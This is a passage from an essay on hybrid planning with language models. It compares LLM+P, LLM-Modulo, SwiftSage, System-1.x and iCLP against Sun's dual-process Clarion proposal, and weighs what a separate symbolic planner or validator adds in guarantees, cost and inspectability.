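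LLM+P needs a good example in its prompt, and without one it solved none of the 140 tasks. In one Blocksworld file, GPT-4 used a made-up name for the condition that the robot's arm is empty and left out the fact that a block was on the table. When the prompt included the PDDL file for a similar problem, GPT-4 corrected both mistakes and the planner solved the task.

If a fact is missing, the planner often finds no solution, which at least reveals an error. A false fact can be worse, because the planner guarantees only that its plan is valid for the file it was given, not that the file is accurate. If GPT-4 writes that the dirty mug is clean, the planner may return "take the mug, put it on the desk", and a validator that uses the same file will accept that plan.

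People still have to describe the actions, though language models may help with that too. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models and found that some can write actions to complete a PDDL file. A person would need to check those actions carefully, because a mistake in an action affects every plan that uses it.

In LLM-Modulo, which Subbarao Kambhampati's group proposed in 2024, the language model writes plans and external critics check them. One critic might be the validator VAL, and another might check whether the plan suits the user's preferences. The problems they find are added to the next prompt, and the loop continues until a plan passes their checks or the program stops without one.

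Valmeekam and colleagues had already tried the basic loop with GPT-4 and VAL in 2023, with up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 eventually solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of the delivery problems, but only 10% of the Blocksworld problems with misleading names. A checker can reject bad plans, but the model still has to produce a good one. GPT-4's original success rate in Blocksworld was 34%. If each attempt had an independent 34% chance of success, 15 attempts would almost always be enough. The 82% result suggests that the model repeatedly fails on the same problems, even with feedback.

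LLM+P and LLM-Modulo correspond to different roles in Sun's proposal. LLM+P replaces the language model's planning, while LLM-Modulo checks and corrects it. Both have a symbolic component with a model of what each action does, which the knife example lacks.

### An implicit plan for written reasoning

A method called iCLP (2025) reverses Sun's arrangement by making the plan implicit and writing out the steps that follow it. Its designers extract short written plans from worked solutions and train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, to represent each plan with codes from a fixed list. They then fine-tune a language model on these codes and the matching solutions. Given a new problem, the model produces codes before reasoning in ordinary language. The designers report better accuracy and efficiency in mathematics and programming.

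These codes are partly explicit and partly implicit. They are discrete, so a program can copy or swap them, but they have to be decoded to be understood, so the plan is implicit to someone who reads only the output. Swapping the codes of two problems and comparing the solutions would test whether the model follows them.

The table compares how the five systems divide the work.

| System | One part | Other part | How control passes |
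|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftSage | Small model picks actions | GPT-4 sets subgoals and lists actions | Fixed rules, such as five steps without points |
| System-1.x | Fast planner writes a plan directly | Slow planner writes out a search | A trained controller divides the problem in advance |
| LLM+P | GPT-4 translates the problem | Classical planner finds the plan | Always in the same order |
| LLM-Modulo | Language model proposes plans | Critics check them | Back and forth until the critics accept |
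| iCLP | Model produces plan codes | Same model writes the reasoning | Codes first, then text |

Only the results from LLM+P, LLM-Modulo and the version of System-1.x with A* bear on Sun's claim about symbols, and they are evidence for a separate symbolic component. SwiftSage uses GPT-4 as its deliberate component, whereas Sun classes language models as intuitive. The standard version of System-1.x uses the same language model for both kinds of planning. These two systems show that using more computation on the difficult parts of a task can help.

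### Can one model do both jobs?

All of these systems except iCLP date from 2023 or 2024, when language models planned badly on their own. The best reasoning models now rival classical planners. When such a model rejects one of its steps and tries another, its chain of thought resembles the inner dialogue in Sun's proposal, except that one network generates both sides.

Sun replies that human intuition can also become good at reasoning. A trained logician can reason correctly without consciously going through the steps, and a chess master may see a good move before analysing it. He concludes that good performance on reasoning tasks does not show that a model has more than intuition.

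The reply is sound but limited, and it weakens his earlier argument. In 2024, he took the limited symbolic abilities of language models as a sign that they were intuitive. If strong abilities are also compatible with intuition, performance cannot show whether the models are intuitive. The comparison with the logician is also imperfect, because the logician skips the steps, while a reasoning model often writes out thousands of words of them, and on some tasks its answer depends on that text.

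Whether or not such a model counts as implicit, a more useful question is what an outside symbolic component adds to it.

### Does the mind have two systems?

Sun also defends the split as an account of human thinking, and some psychologists reject that account. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the properties supposed to define the two systems do not reliably occur together. An experienced driver, for example, steers on purpose, which is supposedly typical of deliberate thinking, but with very little effort, which is supposedly typical of intuition. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, so rule-following cannot distinguish them.

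Sun's version avoids the most common objection because it doesn't depend on speed. He cites experiments on implicit learning and memory, in which people acquire knowledge they cannot put into words. But these experiments could also fit a single system whose contents are more or less accessible. His explicit processes also combine several properties, including symbols, precision, rules and access to consciousness. Language models give a reason to doubt that these must go together. GPT-5, a network with distributed representations, produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps that followed exact rules throughout.

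If the critics are right, Clarion loses some of its support as a model of the mind. This doesn't affect the case for LLM+P, because a classical planner can be useful whether or not the human mind contains anything like one.

### What a separate component adds

The systems above show that planning can be divided. Whether this helps depends on what information each part has and how well the undivided system already works. A perfect planner can add at most five percentage points to a model that already solves 95% of the problems. LLM+P's improvement from 24 tasks to 97 is therefore weak evidence of how much a planner would help a current reasoning model on the same tasks.

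Splitting planning can still be worthwhile because it can reduce the computing resources needed. Classical planners run on ordinary processors, and SwiftSage used less than half as many tokens per action as ReAct. But someone has to write a description of the actions for the planner, and Swift needed thousands of training examples. That work makes more sense for a robot that will handle similar requests every day than for a task that comes up once.

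Sun also argues for a separate explicit component because people can inspect it. Researchers have weakened this argument by decoding readable plans from networks such as the DRC agent. But a probe finds only the properties it was trained to find, while a PDDL plan lists every action. People can also correct a symbolic rule directly, without first finding where a network stores it.

A symbolic level does not necessarily describe the neural one accurately. Sun's specification allows Clarion to obtain rules by prompting a language model for them. As can happen with written reasoning, the model may output a rule that is sensible and easy to read but differs from whatever determines its actions. Enforcing the rule would at least limit what the agent could do, but Clarion does not enforce it when it chooses between the levels at random.

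The strongest argument for a separate component is the need for guarantees. A validator can provide them without finding the plan itself, as long as the description of the problem is accurate. The argument therefore supports an independent checker more than a second planner.

None of this makes a split necessary for producing good plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no planner or other tools in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, and the DRC agent plans its routes without any symbolic part. Sun acknowledges that language models might eventually handle all symbolic processing. Even then, he argues, people should build the two parts separately so that they can understand and control the result.
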